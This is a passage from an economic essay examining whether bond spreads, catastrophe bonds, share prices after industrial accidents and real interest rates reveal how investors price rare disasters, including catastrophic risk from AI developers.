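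Sudden changes in the prospect of a rescue give more direct evidence. When the government saved Bear Stearns' creditors, spreads fell more at large institutions than at small ones. When it let Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008, spreads rose by over 100 basis points more at the large ones. Lehman's failure could have hurt large institutions directly, but the result held when Acharya and colleagues accounted for firms that had declared an exposure to Lehman. They found no comparable pattern around the emergency measures of spring 2020. Large institutions diverged from small ones on one date, but the difference vanished in a comparison with large companies outside finance. The Federal Reserve was supporting the whole economy at the time, which weakens this evidence because it might have reassured investors in both kinds of large company.

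During the crisis, investors saw some risk in even the biggest firms. From October 2008 the FDIC sold formal guarantees for some new bonds, and 16 companies, including Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, had both guaranteed and ordinary bonds on the market. Acharya and colleagues found that spreads on the guaranteed bonds were 90% lower than on the ordinary ones. An implicit guarantee is worth less than a written one because the government can decide not to honour it.

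### How large the guarantee was and how much remains

The guarantee's value to a bank is the interest it saves. An earlier version of *The End of Market Discipline?* estimated that large institutions saved an average of about 28 basis points a year from 1990 to 2010, and more than 120 in 2009. The saving was largest when the banks were in the most danger, because a promise to cover losses is worth more when losses are likely.

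Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, estimated the chance that the government would rescue an insolvent bank. They built a model of how investors value a bank and fitted it to the accounts, debt prices, share prices and share options of six large US banks. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the estimated chance of no rescue was about 5% before the crisis and about 10% afterwards, and it later reached as much as 20%. On average the model still implies that a rescue is about 87% likely.

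Berndt and colleagues also found that, at the same risk of insolvency, these banks paid roughly 170% more for wholesale debt (borrowing from professional investors) after the crisis than before. The two findings are consistent. If the chance of no rescue rises from 5% to 13%, creditors' expected loss becomes 2.6 times as high, close to the 2.7-fold increase in what the banks paid. So a modest loss of confidence in rescues can cause a large rise in spreads.

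*Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2025) examines why spreads on US banks' unsecured debt stayed well above their pre-crisis level even though regulators had forced the banks to borrow less. Put options on a bank's shares pay out when the share price collapses, so their prices imply a probability of default. Dividing the default swap spread by this probability gives the loss that creditors expect if the bank defaults. Falasconi estimates this loss at about 10% of the debt before the crisis, 40% during it, near 30% for much of the 2010s and about 20% by 2020.

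Higher expected losses could mean fewer rescues or worse assets, so Falasconi uses a model of the banking system to separate the two. If creditors stop expecting a rescue, debt becomes more expensive, so banks borrow less and are less likely to default. If assets get worse, spreads and default risk rise together. Average spreads rose 34 basis points after 2010. Falasconi estimates that lower odds of rescue added 28 points and weaker assets and earnings added 18, while tighter regulation subtracted about 12.

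These studies find that creditors of large US banks expect more losses than they did before 2008, but they differ on how much of the guarantee is left. Acharya and colleagues found no remaining gap between large and small institutions, while Berndt and colleagues still find rescue very likely. One reason for the difference is that the main test used by Acharya and colleagues measures percentage changes in spreads. In the table above, doubling the risk doubles the spread in every row, so a steady guarantee could lower a large bank's spreads without affecting that test. However, Acharya and colleagues also compared movements in bond and share prices, which avoids this weakness, and again found no gap after 2012.

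The high estimated chance of rescue depends on how much creditors would lose without one, which researchers can hardly observe because the largest banks so rarely fail without help. With a 2% chance of default and a spread of 13 basis points, the implied chance of rescue is 87% if creditors would otherwise lose half their money, but about 68% if they would lose only a fifth. The change in the chance of rescue over time is therefore better established than its level at any one moment.

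Even the estimated change in bailout expectations depends on the method and period. *Bank rescues and bailout expectations* infers these expectations from the relation between credit spreads and share returns. It finds that they peaked after the interventions that followed Lehman's failure, then fell back to, but not below, their pre-crisis levels once Dodd-Frank was under way. Acharya and colleagues report that Afonso, Blank and Santos (2018) compared the bonds of parent companies with those of their subsidiaries. The new takeover powers are meant to put losses on the parent's creditors first, so the parent's spread should have risen relative to the subsidiary's. It had not, and the three concluded that investors still doubted the reforms.

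### What investors missed even when they were watching

Even bondholders with an incentive to monitor a bank can't see the loan files and internal reports that its supervisors can. *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues, 2001) compared the grades that government examiners gave large US banks with the spreads on their parent companies' debt. The examiners found information relevant to the debt's value that its price did not immediately reflect.

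Market prices are most useful once trouble has begun. *Systemic Risk Measures* (Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret, 2024) examined market-based measures of danger to the financial system from the panic of 1907 to the bank failures of 2023. It found that they added some information to what regulators could learn from balance sheets, and were more informative when stress was severe. *Banking Crises Without Panics* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2020) likewise found that large falls in bank shares tended to come before panics, in data from 46 countries going back to 1870. So shareholders often recognise losses before the public does, although by then the bank has already taken the risk. Such a warning may leave time to act if a disaster unfolds over months, but would be of little use if it happens all at once.

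Low spreads are therefore weak evidence that a firm is safe. Investors may have judged the danger small, they may expect somebody else to bear the loss, or they may not have thought about it. Researchers needed decades of bond prices, several failures and repeated changes in rescue policy to begin to separate these explanations in banking, where lenders had long experience of failures. Investors judging a kind of disaster that has never happened would have much less information.

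## How markets price rare disasters

Investors can demand higher returns for the risk of a disaster that has never happened, if they think about it and expect to bear part of the loss. Some economists believe that a persistent fear of rare collapses explains much of the return on shares, while others believe that investors ignore unlikely events until something reminds them. The evidence comes from a century of share returns, bonds that insure against hurricanes and earthquakes, and the share prices of companies that caused industrial accidents.

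### The rare-disaster account of share returns

From 1954 to 2004, shares in the G7 countries returned an average of 8.7% a year after inflation, while short-term government bills returned 1.7%. Economists call the difference the equity premium. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that a standard economic model could not account for it. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, calculates that without disasters the premium should be θσ², where θ measures how much people dislike risk and σ is the volatility of economic growth. With θ at 4, near the top of the usual range, and σ at 2%, the premium is 0.16%. To reach the observed 7%, θ would have to be 175.

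Rietz (1988), in *The equity risk premium*, proposed that investors also demanded higher returns for bearing a small chance of an extreme crash. In this view, shareholders who earned high returns in quiet years had been "compensated for the crashes that happened not to occur".

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that both consumption and the value of shares fall by half, while government bills still pay in full. The average loss is 0.5% a year, but it comes when people need the money most. In the standard model with θ = 4, an extra dollar is worth 2⁴ = 16 times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. In years without a disaster, shareholders therefore require a return 1% × 0.5 × 16 = 8 percentage points higher than the return on bills. Subtracting the average loss leaves an average premium of 7.5 points. If consumption and share values fell by a quarter instead of half, the premium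 would be about 0.5 points, so the result depends mostly on the worst events.

Mehra and Prescott (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, replied that the possibility of rare crashes did not resolve the puzzle. Barro thought that most sceptics found such crashes implausible, so he counted them. In 35 countries over the twentieth century, output per person fell by 15% or more on 60 occasions, a chance of about 1.7% a year for each country. The average fall was 29%, and Germany and Greece each lost 64% around the Second World War. Barro added these disasters to the model and assumed that governments defaulted on their bills or inflated them away in 40% of cases. This gave a premium of 3.6%, or 5.4% if companies also borrow. With risk aversion (θ) at 3 instead of 4, the 3.6% drops to 1.6%.

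Xavier Gabaix's *Variable Rare Disasters* later extended the model by letting the expected severity of a disaster change over time. Share prices then fall when investors come to expect a worse disaster, even if none occurs. This would help explain why share prices move so much more than dividends.

In Barro's model, share prices can be high because investors fear disaster. Raising the yearly chance of disaster from zero to 1.7% roughly doubles the ratio of share prices to earnings, from 9.7 to 19.6. The danger makes shares less attractive relative to bills, but it also makes people want to save more, which pushes up share prices too. In *Flaws in the Rietz-Barro Explanation of the Equity Premium*, a post for Equitable Growth, the economist Brad DeLong rejects as implausible the model's implication that investors were unusually afraid of disaster in 1929 and 2000, when share prices were high.

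The effect also requires a disaster that hits everyone. Barro finds that share prices fall when only one country becomes more dangerous and foreigners can trade its shares. By the same reasoning, a danger confined to one AI developer should lower its valuation, while a danger to the whole world might not.

### Disasters missing from the record

Rietz's account is hard to test because the disaster may not appear in the data. Economists call this a peso problem. In the early 1970s traders kept selling Mexican pesos for future delivery at less than the fixed official rate. They looked wrong for years, until Mexico devalued in 1976.

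Years without a disaster provide little information about the probability of a rare one. At 95% confidence, a hundred such years rule out only yearly probabilities above about 3%, and ten rule out only those above 26%. In the example above, a yearly probability anywhere between zero and 3% would justify a premium anywhere between zero and 22.5%.

Barro pooled many countries to get a larger sample of disasters, but the two world wars and the Great Depression struck many of them at once. He notes that counting only those three global shocks puts the chance of a disaster at 3% a year. Three events are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 9%, so an economist can nearly always find odds of disaster that would justify a given share price. In *Asset Pricing with Endogenous Disasters*, Tiu and Yoeli try to limit this freedom by modelling where disasters come from. In their model,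 frictions in the labour market can turn small declines in productivity into mass unemployment. They can therefore set its parameters from employment data, but no comparable data exist for AI catastrophes.

### Neglected risks

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) assumes that investors ignore certain unlikely risks altogether. Investors also want securities that look safe, and banks issue too many of them because nobody accounts for the hidden risk.

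An invented example shows how neglecting an unlikely outcome can lead to a sudden sale. A bond pays $100 in a boom (80% likely) or a mild downturn (15%), and $60 in a deep slump (5%). It is worth $98 on average, but an investor who considers only the two most likely outcomes will pay $100. Then bad news changes the odds to 45%, 25% and 30%. The slump is now the second most likely outcome, so she considers it instead of the mild downturn. She divides the odds between boom and slump, 60 to 40, and values the bond at $84, although it is worth $88. Having overpaid for the bond, she now sells it for less than it is worth. Gennaioli and colleagues conclude that markets can become fragile in this way even if nobody has borrowed to invest, because investors hold so many of these securities.

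Rietz's theory predicts that investors earn extra returns in calm years because they charge for the risk of disaster, while the theory of Gennaioli and colleagues predicts no extra returns because investors neglect the risk. Baron and Xiong found poor returns on bank shares after lending booms, which fits neglect better. But both theories may be right about different dangers. Investors may well charge for the risk of another Great Depression, since people remember the last one, while overlooking a disaster without precedent.

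### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond gives a cleaner test because a specialist firm estimates the odds of the disaster before investors agree a price. It works as follows:

1. An insurer or government that wants protection, called the sponsor, signs an insurance contract with a special-purpose company that does nothing else.
2. The special-purpose company sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets as collateral.
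3. The sponsor pays the company a regular premium. The company passes this on to investors, together with the interest on the collateral, as the bond's coupon. The premium is the investors' spread.
4. If an event defined in the contract, called the trigger, happens before the bond matures, the company pays some or all of the collateral to the sponsor and investors lose that money.
5. If the trigger doesn't occur, investors get their principal back.

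In the second quarter of 2026, 81% of new catastrophe bonds by value used the sponsor's own insurance claims as the trigger, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). Another 15% used the losses of the whole insurance industry, and about 3% used a physical measurement, such as the strength of an earthquake. A physical measurement is quick to verify but may not match the sponsor's actual losses.

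The expected loss is the share of principal that investors can expect to lose on average each year. A bond with a 2% chance each year of losing everything has an expected loss of 2%. If it pays a spread of 6% above the safe rate, investors holding $100 million of these bonds receive an extra $6 million a year, lose $2 million on average, and keep $4 million. The multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss, which is 3 here. Investors break even on average at a multiple of 1.

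The market has become much cheaper for sponsors since the second quarter of 2023, when the average multiple was 4.82. The table gives more recent averages from Artemis, with expected loss calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter | Spread | Expected loss | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 7.23% | 2.30% | 3.14 |
| Q1 2026 | 7.12% | 2.70% | 2.61 |
| Q2 2026 | 6.63% | 2.89% | 2.29 |

Catastrophe bond investors were taking more risk for less money in 2026. Risk spreads fell further in October (Evans, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*, 2026). They kept falling in November before rising slightly in the last week (Evans, *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*, 2026).

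Even so, an average multiple above 2 is higher than the rare-disaster model would predict. A hurricane in Florida hardly affects consumption in the rest of the world, and these bonds move largely independently of other investments, according to Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu* (2026). Investors who hold a few of them in a broad portfolio should be content with a premium little above the expected loss.

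This is partly because such insurance ties up a lot of money. Each dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral, whereas an ordinary reinsurer (an insurer of insurers) can use the same capital to back many risks that are unlikely to happen together. Brad Adderley of the law firm Appleby makes this comparison in *Commingling Of Risks* (Mondaq, 2026).

Capital also becomes scarce after a disaster. Reinsurance prices rose sharply in January 2023, after Hurricane Ian struck Florida the previous September, and fell at the January renewals of 2025 and 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Catastrophe bond spreads widened after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 and attracted new investors, according to GARP (2025), an association of risk managers. These swings could reflect fear that rises after an event and then fades, as Gennaioli and colleagues describe, or a shortage of capital followed by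 an influx.

Investors may also distrust the estimate of expected loss. Insured losses from severe thunderstorms in the United States averaged about $4 billion a year from 1998 to 2005 and more than $40 billion from 2021 to 2025, according to Verisk data published by Artemis. A model fitted to the earlier years would have produced estimates far too low for the later ones. If the true expected loss on our example bond is 3%, its multiple is 2 instead of 3.

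Investors tend to earn the highest multiple of expected loss on the rarest disasters. Some bonds with an expected loss below 1% paid more than ten times that loss, while the riskiest bond sold in the second quarter of 2026 paid 26%, about twice its expected loss of 13.09%. The lowest spread on any bond that quarter was 1.95%. So investors charge in advance for unlikely disasters when a contract names the disaster and somebody has estimated the odds.

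Investors often stay away when nobody can estimate the odds well. Nearly all the bonds sold in the first half of 2026 covered natural disasters. Casualty sidecars let investors share in an insurer's liability business. Adderley told Artemis that he had worked on four or five of them the year before, but only two reached the market, which he attributed partly to uncertainty about the tail risk. Liability claims are closer than hurricane damage to what an AI developer would face after an accident.

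### Share prices after industrial accidents

Shareholders in an ordinary company have no contract that lists the disasters they are insuring against, so researchers have looked at how share prices moved after accidents. But a sharp fall doesn't prove that investors had neglected the risk. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of an accident that halves its value. Investors who price this correctly pay a little less for the shares and earn an extra 0.5% in each year without an accident, but the shares still halve when the accident happens.

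The extra return in quiet years is almost impossible to detect. If the share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, as a typical share's might, it would take about 10,000 years of data to distinguish an extra 0.5% a year from chance. Even with data on a hundred companies whose returns were unrelated, it would take a century. Event studies therefore show much more about how investors respond to an accident than about how much extra return they had required for bearing the risk.

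The best-known fast market response to a disaster followed the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market*, studied the shares of the shuttle's four main contractors. All four fell within minutes. By the end of the day Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had lost almost 12%, while Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell had each lost between 2% and 3%. A presidential commission took until June to confirm that a seal in Thiokol's booster had failed. Investors singled out the right company within a day, but too late to prevent the accident. Thiokol's own engineers had argued against the launch the evening before, but investors did not know this.

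A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Little radiation escaped, but the owner, General Public Utilities, lost a new reactor and had to pay for a long clean-up. Within a month it cut its quarterly dividend from 45 cents to 25. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices* (Hill and Schneeweis, 1983) found that shares in other utilities also fell, and that shares in utilities with nuclear plants fell more than the rest.

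These utilities had suffered no damage, so their shares fell because investors now thought nuclear accidents more likely, expected stricter rules, or both. The earlier prices had not fully reflected a danger that investors later took more seriously. A 1975 government study had put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Investors who relied on it had good reason to revise their estimates, so the fall in prices isn't necessarily evidence of neglect in the sense of Gennaioli and colleagues.

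The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. BP's shares in New York fell 55%, from $60.48 at the close that day to $27.02 on 25 June. The S&P 500 fell about 11% over the same period, so BP's abnormal return, by the simplest measure, was about minus 44%. Most of the fall came well after the explosion, as estimates of the leak grew and the US government pressed BP to pay. BP eventually put its total cost at about $65 billion before tax. Exxon Mobil's shares fell only slightly more than the wider market, although the government halted deepwater drilling for every company for several months.

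BP's investors had some warning, because an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 workers in 2005 and the company's safety record was notorious. Any discount they had applied was small compared with their later losses, but this would also be true if they had judged the odds of a disaster correctly.

Shares in Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, fell 57% in the three trading days after the accident on 11 March 2011. They would probably have fallen faster if the Tokyo exchange had not limited daily price moves. Kawashima and Takeda (2012), in *The Effect of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident on Stock Prices of Electric Power Utilities in Japan*, found that shares in other utilities with nuclear plants fell more than shares in those without, but investors did not single out the utilities that used the same type of reactor as Fukushima. They seem to have worried about what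 the government would do to the whole industry, and by May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped.

Tepco's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant, but the company did not publish the result. Even shareholders who had known would have had limited reason to care about the full damage, because they could lose only what their shares were worth. Tepco's stock market value was about ¥3.4 trillion before the 2011 accident, and in 2016 the government estimated that compensation, clean-up and decommissioning would cost ¥21.5 trillion. The state lent Tepco the money to keep paying victims and took control of the company in 2012, and its bondholders lost nothing.

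## Whether interest rates and bond prices reflect catastrophic AI risk

Share prices can fall after an industrial accident, but no market would remain after human extinction, so any sign that investors expect extinction has to appear beforehand. One possible sign is a high real interest rate (the rate lenders earn after inflation), because people who doubt that they have a future have less reason to save. But people who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save, so a high rate could reflect either belief.

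### Why extinction and explosive growth would both raise rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real rates would rise if investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They consider one outcome in which AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year and another in which it causes human extinction.

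The argument starts with someone deciding whether to lend a dollar for a year. She gives up a dollar of spending now and gets 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. She values those future dollars less if she is impatient (at a rate ρ) or if there is a chance δ that everyone will be dead before she can spend them. She also values them less if her consumption will have grown by g, because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. How much less depends on γ, which measures her dislike of uneven consumption over time. She is indifferent between lending and spending when

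(1 + r)(1 − δ) = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ.

For small numbers this is roughly

r = ρ + δ + γg.

If lenders earned more than this, people would save more and push the rate down, and the reverse would happen if they earned less. The table uses ρ = 1% and γ = 1.

| What people expect | Yearly chance of extinction (δ) | Growth (g) | Real rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Ordinary growth with a danger of extinction | 2% | 2% | 5% |
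| Faster growth | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| Explosive growth | 0% | 30% | 31% |

If the rate rises from 3% to 5%, we can't tell from the rate alone whether people have become more frightened or more hopeful.

A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over thirty years would alarm many people, but it would add only about 0.35 percentage points to the thirty-year interest rate, because it amounts to a yearly chance of about 0.35%.

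The formula covers only disasters that nobody survives. Savings are especially valuable to people who live through a disaster, so fear of a survivable one lowers safe rates, as in the rare-disaster model. With γ = 1, a 1% yearly chance that everyone's consumption halves lowers the real rate by about one point, if governments still pay their debts. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by about as much, so investors who feared both would accept about the same rate as investors who feared neither.

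### What the historical data show

The evidence that expected growth raises real rates is fairly good. Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. However, even the longest series, Britain's, starts in 1985 and so contains fewer than two separate 20-year periods. Chow and colleagues therefore also tested whether real rates moved with surveys of expected growth and with bursts of valuable patents, and used professional inflation forecasts to estimate real rates in 89 countries. Higher expected growth was associated with higher real rates in these tests too.

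The latest version of their paper, from June 2026, again finds that medium-term real rates rise with growth, according to Andrews and Farboodi (2025, revised July 2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, had found a weak or even negative link. The link might not hold for AI. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that economic growth comes in different kinds. If AI mostly creates new kinds of goods, for instance, people might still want to save to buy them.

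There is almost no direct evidence that fear of extinction raises interest rates. In the blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish rely mainly on studies of people who got news about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But a genetic test is much more convincing than a disputed forecast about AI, and no one has measured how a whole population's fear affects interest rates.

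When Chow and colleagues wrote the post, real rates were low. The thirty-year US real rate had ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in 2021 Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI for 30 to 50 years or the bond market was badly wrong. They estimated that if the market was wrong, investors could make at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

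This is good evidence that investors as a group did not expect explosive growth or near-certain extinction within a decade. It is much weaker evidence about smaller risks. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, the formula gives 3% for ordinary growth with no extinction risk, an estimate more than a percentage point too high. An error that large would hide the 0.35-point increase from a 10% chance of extinction over thirty years.

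### Whether AI explains the recent rise in real rates

Real rates have since risen, though AI does not seem to be the cause. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied four estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. All four are based on the prices of inflation-linked US bonds, and all rose by about one percentage point between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and 2025.

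Under the formula, this could mean a 1% yearly chance of extinction, an extra point of growth, or some of each. But most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Christensen and Rudebusch also found that the estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points over the three-day windows around 26 AI model releases.

News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and news from the Federal Reserve's meetings explained none of it. The two economists call the rise a puzzle. Their method would miss a worry about AI that grew slowly between releases, but it gives no evidence of one. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet appeared in interest rates, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

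Companies' spending suggests higher growth than bond prices do. According to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. Andrews and Farboodi report that the Wachters infer high expected growth from this spending, with great uncertainty. Bond investors may be overlooking a boom that technology companies expect, or the companies may be too optimistic. In either case, we can't infer how likely either group thinks a catastrophe is.

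### How bond yields moved when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi provide the most detailed evidence on AI news. Their first draft, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), found that US government bond yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average around model releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

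They added up the daily changes in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, and did the same with a window of 15 days on each side. To judge whether the results could be chance, they repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the releases. Yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the releases, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

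The result is suggestive but not overwhelming. For ten-year bonds, a fall this unusual would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and about 4% of the time in the longer one. A test that makes weaker assumptions about release dates puts these probabilities at 4% and 19%. After Andrews and Farboodi corrected for testing many maturities, the longer-window results were no longer statistically significant. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so many of the windows overlap.

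Andrews and Farboodi then used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, to separate encouraging releases from disappointing ones. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that seemed to bring general AI closer.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if faster progress made investors think explosive growth or extinction was nearer. Using a simple model with γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release would have lowered investors' expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or some combination of the two. The extreme outcomes are extinction and extreme abundance, which the model can't distinguish because an extra dollar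 would be worthless in both.

A change of 0.098 points per release, multiplied by 30 releases, is 2.93 points. Investors would have had to start with at least that high a yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance, which is hard to believe. The estimate also changed a great deal between drafts. It was 0.132 points in the first and 0.208 in the September 2025 version, which used a different set of releases and averaged them differently.

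Another test shows that changing fears of extinction can't explain the whole movement. Ordinary government bonds pay a fixed number of dollars and inflation-linked bonds pay more if prices rise, but extinction would make both worthless. If investors had changed only their estimate of the chance of extinction, the prices of both would have moved in proportion. Instead, at longer maturities, ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones, so expectations of inflation or something else must also have changed.

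Andrews and Farboodi also cite a study by Daniel Björkegren, who found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Investors might think that open models spread the gains more widely or that they are more dangerous, and either belief would raise rates.

### Why expecting powerful AI might lower rates

Andrews and Farboodi list several reasons why good news about AI might lower yields. The gains may go mainly to wealthy people, who save more of their income and buy safe bonds. Faster growth may also make the US government more likely to repay its debts. But they found no clear change around releases in the cost of insuring against a US government default, which counts somewhat against that explanation. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the bond manager PIMCO also thinks that AI could lower real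 rates in the medium term by increasing demand for safe assets, even if it eventually raises growth.

The economist Caleb Maresca has built models that point in both directions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will replace human workers and that their wages will go to whoever controls the AI systems. Households with more capital at that point get a larger share of the AI labour, so they all save more to compete, and none gets ahead. Lending money means giving up capital that could have won a larger share, so households demand more interest. If shares are proportional to wealth, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

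According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% in a later model by Maresca, but the safe rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may not share in the gains from AI and may lose income from their work. They would then have good reason to save even in a booming economy.

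Neither model includes extinction, and their assumptions about who owns AI are guesses. But if plausible models of the same technology can give a safe interest rate of either 16% or near zero, we can't infer from the rate what investors believe about AI.

### Why fear of extinction might not reach the rate

Even if some investors expect extinction, they may not respond by borrowing and spending more. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will die within twenty years still has an 80% chance of needing a pension. If she spends her savings and the disaster doesn't happen, she will be poor for the rest of her life. The formula accounts for this by reducing the value of saving only in proportion to the risk, but people may not adjust their saving at all for a danger they find hard to imagine. Lenders also limit how much anyone can borrow against future income.

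On the other hand, a given chance of extinction might reduce saving more than the same chance of personal death. Someone who expects to die young may still save for her children, but extinction would remove that motive too. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger.

Investors also can't hedge against extinction, because a trade on interest rates, like a bet against a developer's shares, couldn't pay out afterward. This weakens the usual reason for trusting market prices, which is that a few well-informed traders can profit by correcting wrong ones. Interest rates would therefore reflect the views of savers in general, weighted by their wealth, with little influence from the best-informed few.

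A trader who foresaw extinction could profit only if other investors became frightened before it happened. She would borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back after their price fell, but this bet is dangerous to hold for decades. For example, she might bet against a thirty-year inflation-linked bond that yields 1.6% and pays everything at the end. If the yield rises to 2.6%, the price falls by about 25% and she profits. If the yield drops to 0.6%, the price rises by about 35%, and her lenders may demand more collateral than she has. Even a drop of 10 basis points, similar to the average around AI releases, would cost her about 3%, so she could lose money on news that seemed to confirm her forecast.

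Other forces would often outweigh the effect of AI risk on a bet that interest rates will rise. The thirty-year US real rate went from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of the year, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate that each percentage point increase in the projected deficit as a share of GDP raises long-term real rates by about 25 basis points. Ageing populations probably push rates down. An investor who bet on rising rates because she feared AI could therefore profit for unrelated reasons.

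### What the rate can reveal about one developer

A single developer's recklessness would be almost undetectable in interest rates. Suppose a developer releases a model early and everyone agrees that this adds a one-off 1% chance of extinction soon afterwards. Spread over the life of a bond, this risk would add about 10 basis points to a ten-year real rate and 3 to a thirty-year rate. By comparison, Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates of the natural rate differ from one another by about 100 basis points. The rate would move even less if investors thought a rival would soon have released a similar model anyway.

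A very large rise in interest rates would be more informative. If long-term real rates went above 10% without high inflation or a debt crisis, we could reasonably suspect that investors expected an enormous change. They might expect abundance, extinction or a scramble to own AI systems, and we could not tell from the rate which company they thought would cause it.

Even if fear of extinction raised interest rates, the increase would be the same for a reckless AI developer as for a cautious one or a supermarket chain. The reckless developer would pay for its own conduct only if lenders charged it a spread above the safe rate because of that conduct.

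Higher rates would also reduce the value of distant profits. A profit of $100 in twenty years is worth about $55 today at a rate of 3% and about $38 at 5%. This would hurt AI developers more than most companies, because so much of their value lies in future earnings. But it would hurt cautious and reckless developers equally, and it would give both a reason to release products sooner, because later profits would lose the most value.

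## How share prices have reacted to AI safety and governance news

Share prices, unlike interest rates, can show how investors react to news about a single developer. Event studies work best for a listed company that suffers one surprise on a known day, as Morton Thiokol did when Challenger exploded. AI safety news rarely fits that pattern, and the two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were both private until Anthropic listed in November 2026.

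### How an event study works

The analyst first estimates how the share usually moves with its market and industry by running a regression on past returns, as Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, explain. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends about a year of daily returns, ending two trading days before the event. The regression gives β, the share's usual move for each 1% move in the market, and α, its average return on days when the market is flat. If R is the share's return on the day of the news and Rₘ is the market's, the abnormal return is

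AR = R − (α + βRₘ).

Suppose α is 0.05%, β is 1.5, and the share falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1%, so its abnormal return is −4.55%. If the share's abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an abnormal return this large in either direction would happen by chance on roughly one day in forty.

When news comes out gradually, analysts add up the abnormal returns over several days, but the noise adds up too. Over three days the standard deviation in the example rises to about 3.5 points, so a total of −4.55% would no longer look unusual.

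Anthropic doesn't yet have a year of past share prices, so an analyst can only subtract the market's return from the share's return. On a day when the market falls, this exaggerates the reaction of a volatile share.

AI companies also now account for so much of the market that subtracting the market's return can hide part of the effect of AI news. Suppose AI companies make up 40% of an index and all fall 10% on bad news about AI, while other shares don't move. The index falls 4%, so each AI company's abnormal return is −6%. Subtracting the return of an index of AI shares would remove the effect altogether. Johannesson and colleagues warn about such spillovers between AI companies, which matter in court when shareholders sue over a fall.

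Spillovers also make it easy to overstate the evidence. If fifty AI shares fall on the same day, that is closer to one observation than to fifty. In research on cyberattacks against listed companies, for example, losses that had looked statistically significant lost their significance after a correction for correlated returns and for the extra volatility around an attack.

### Watching owners and suppliers

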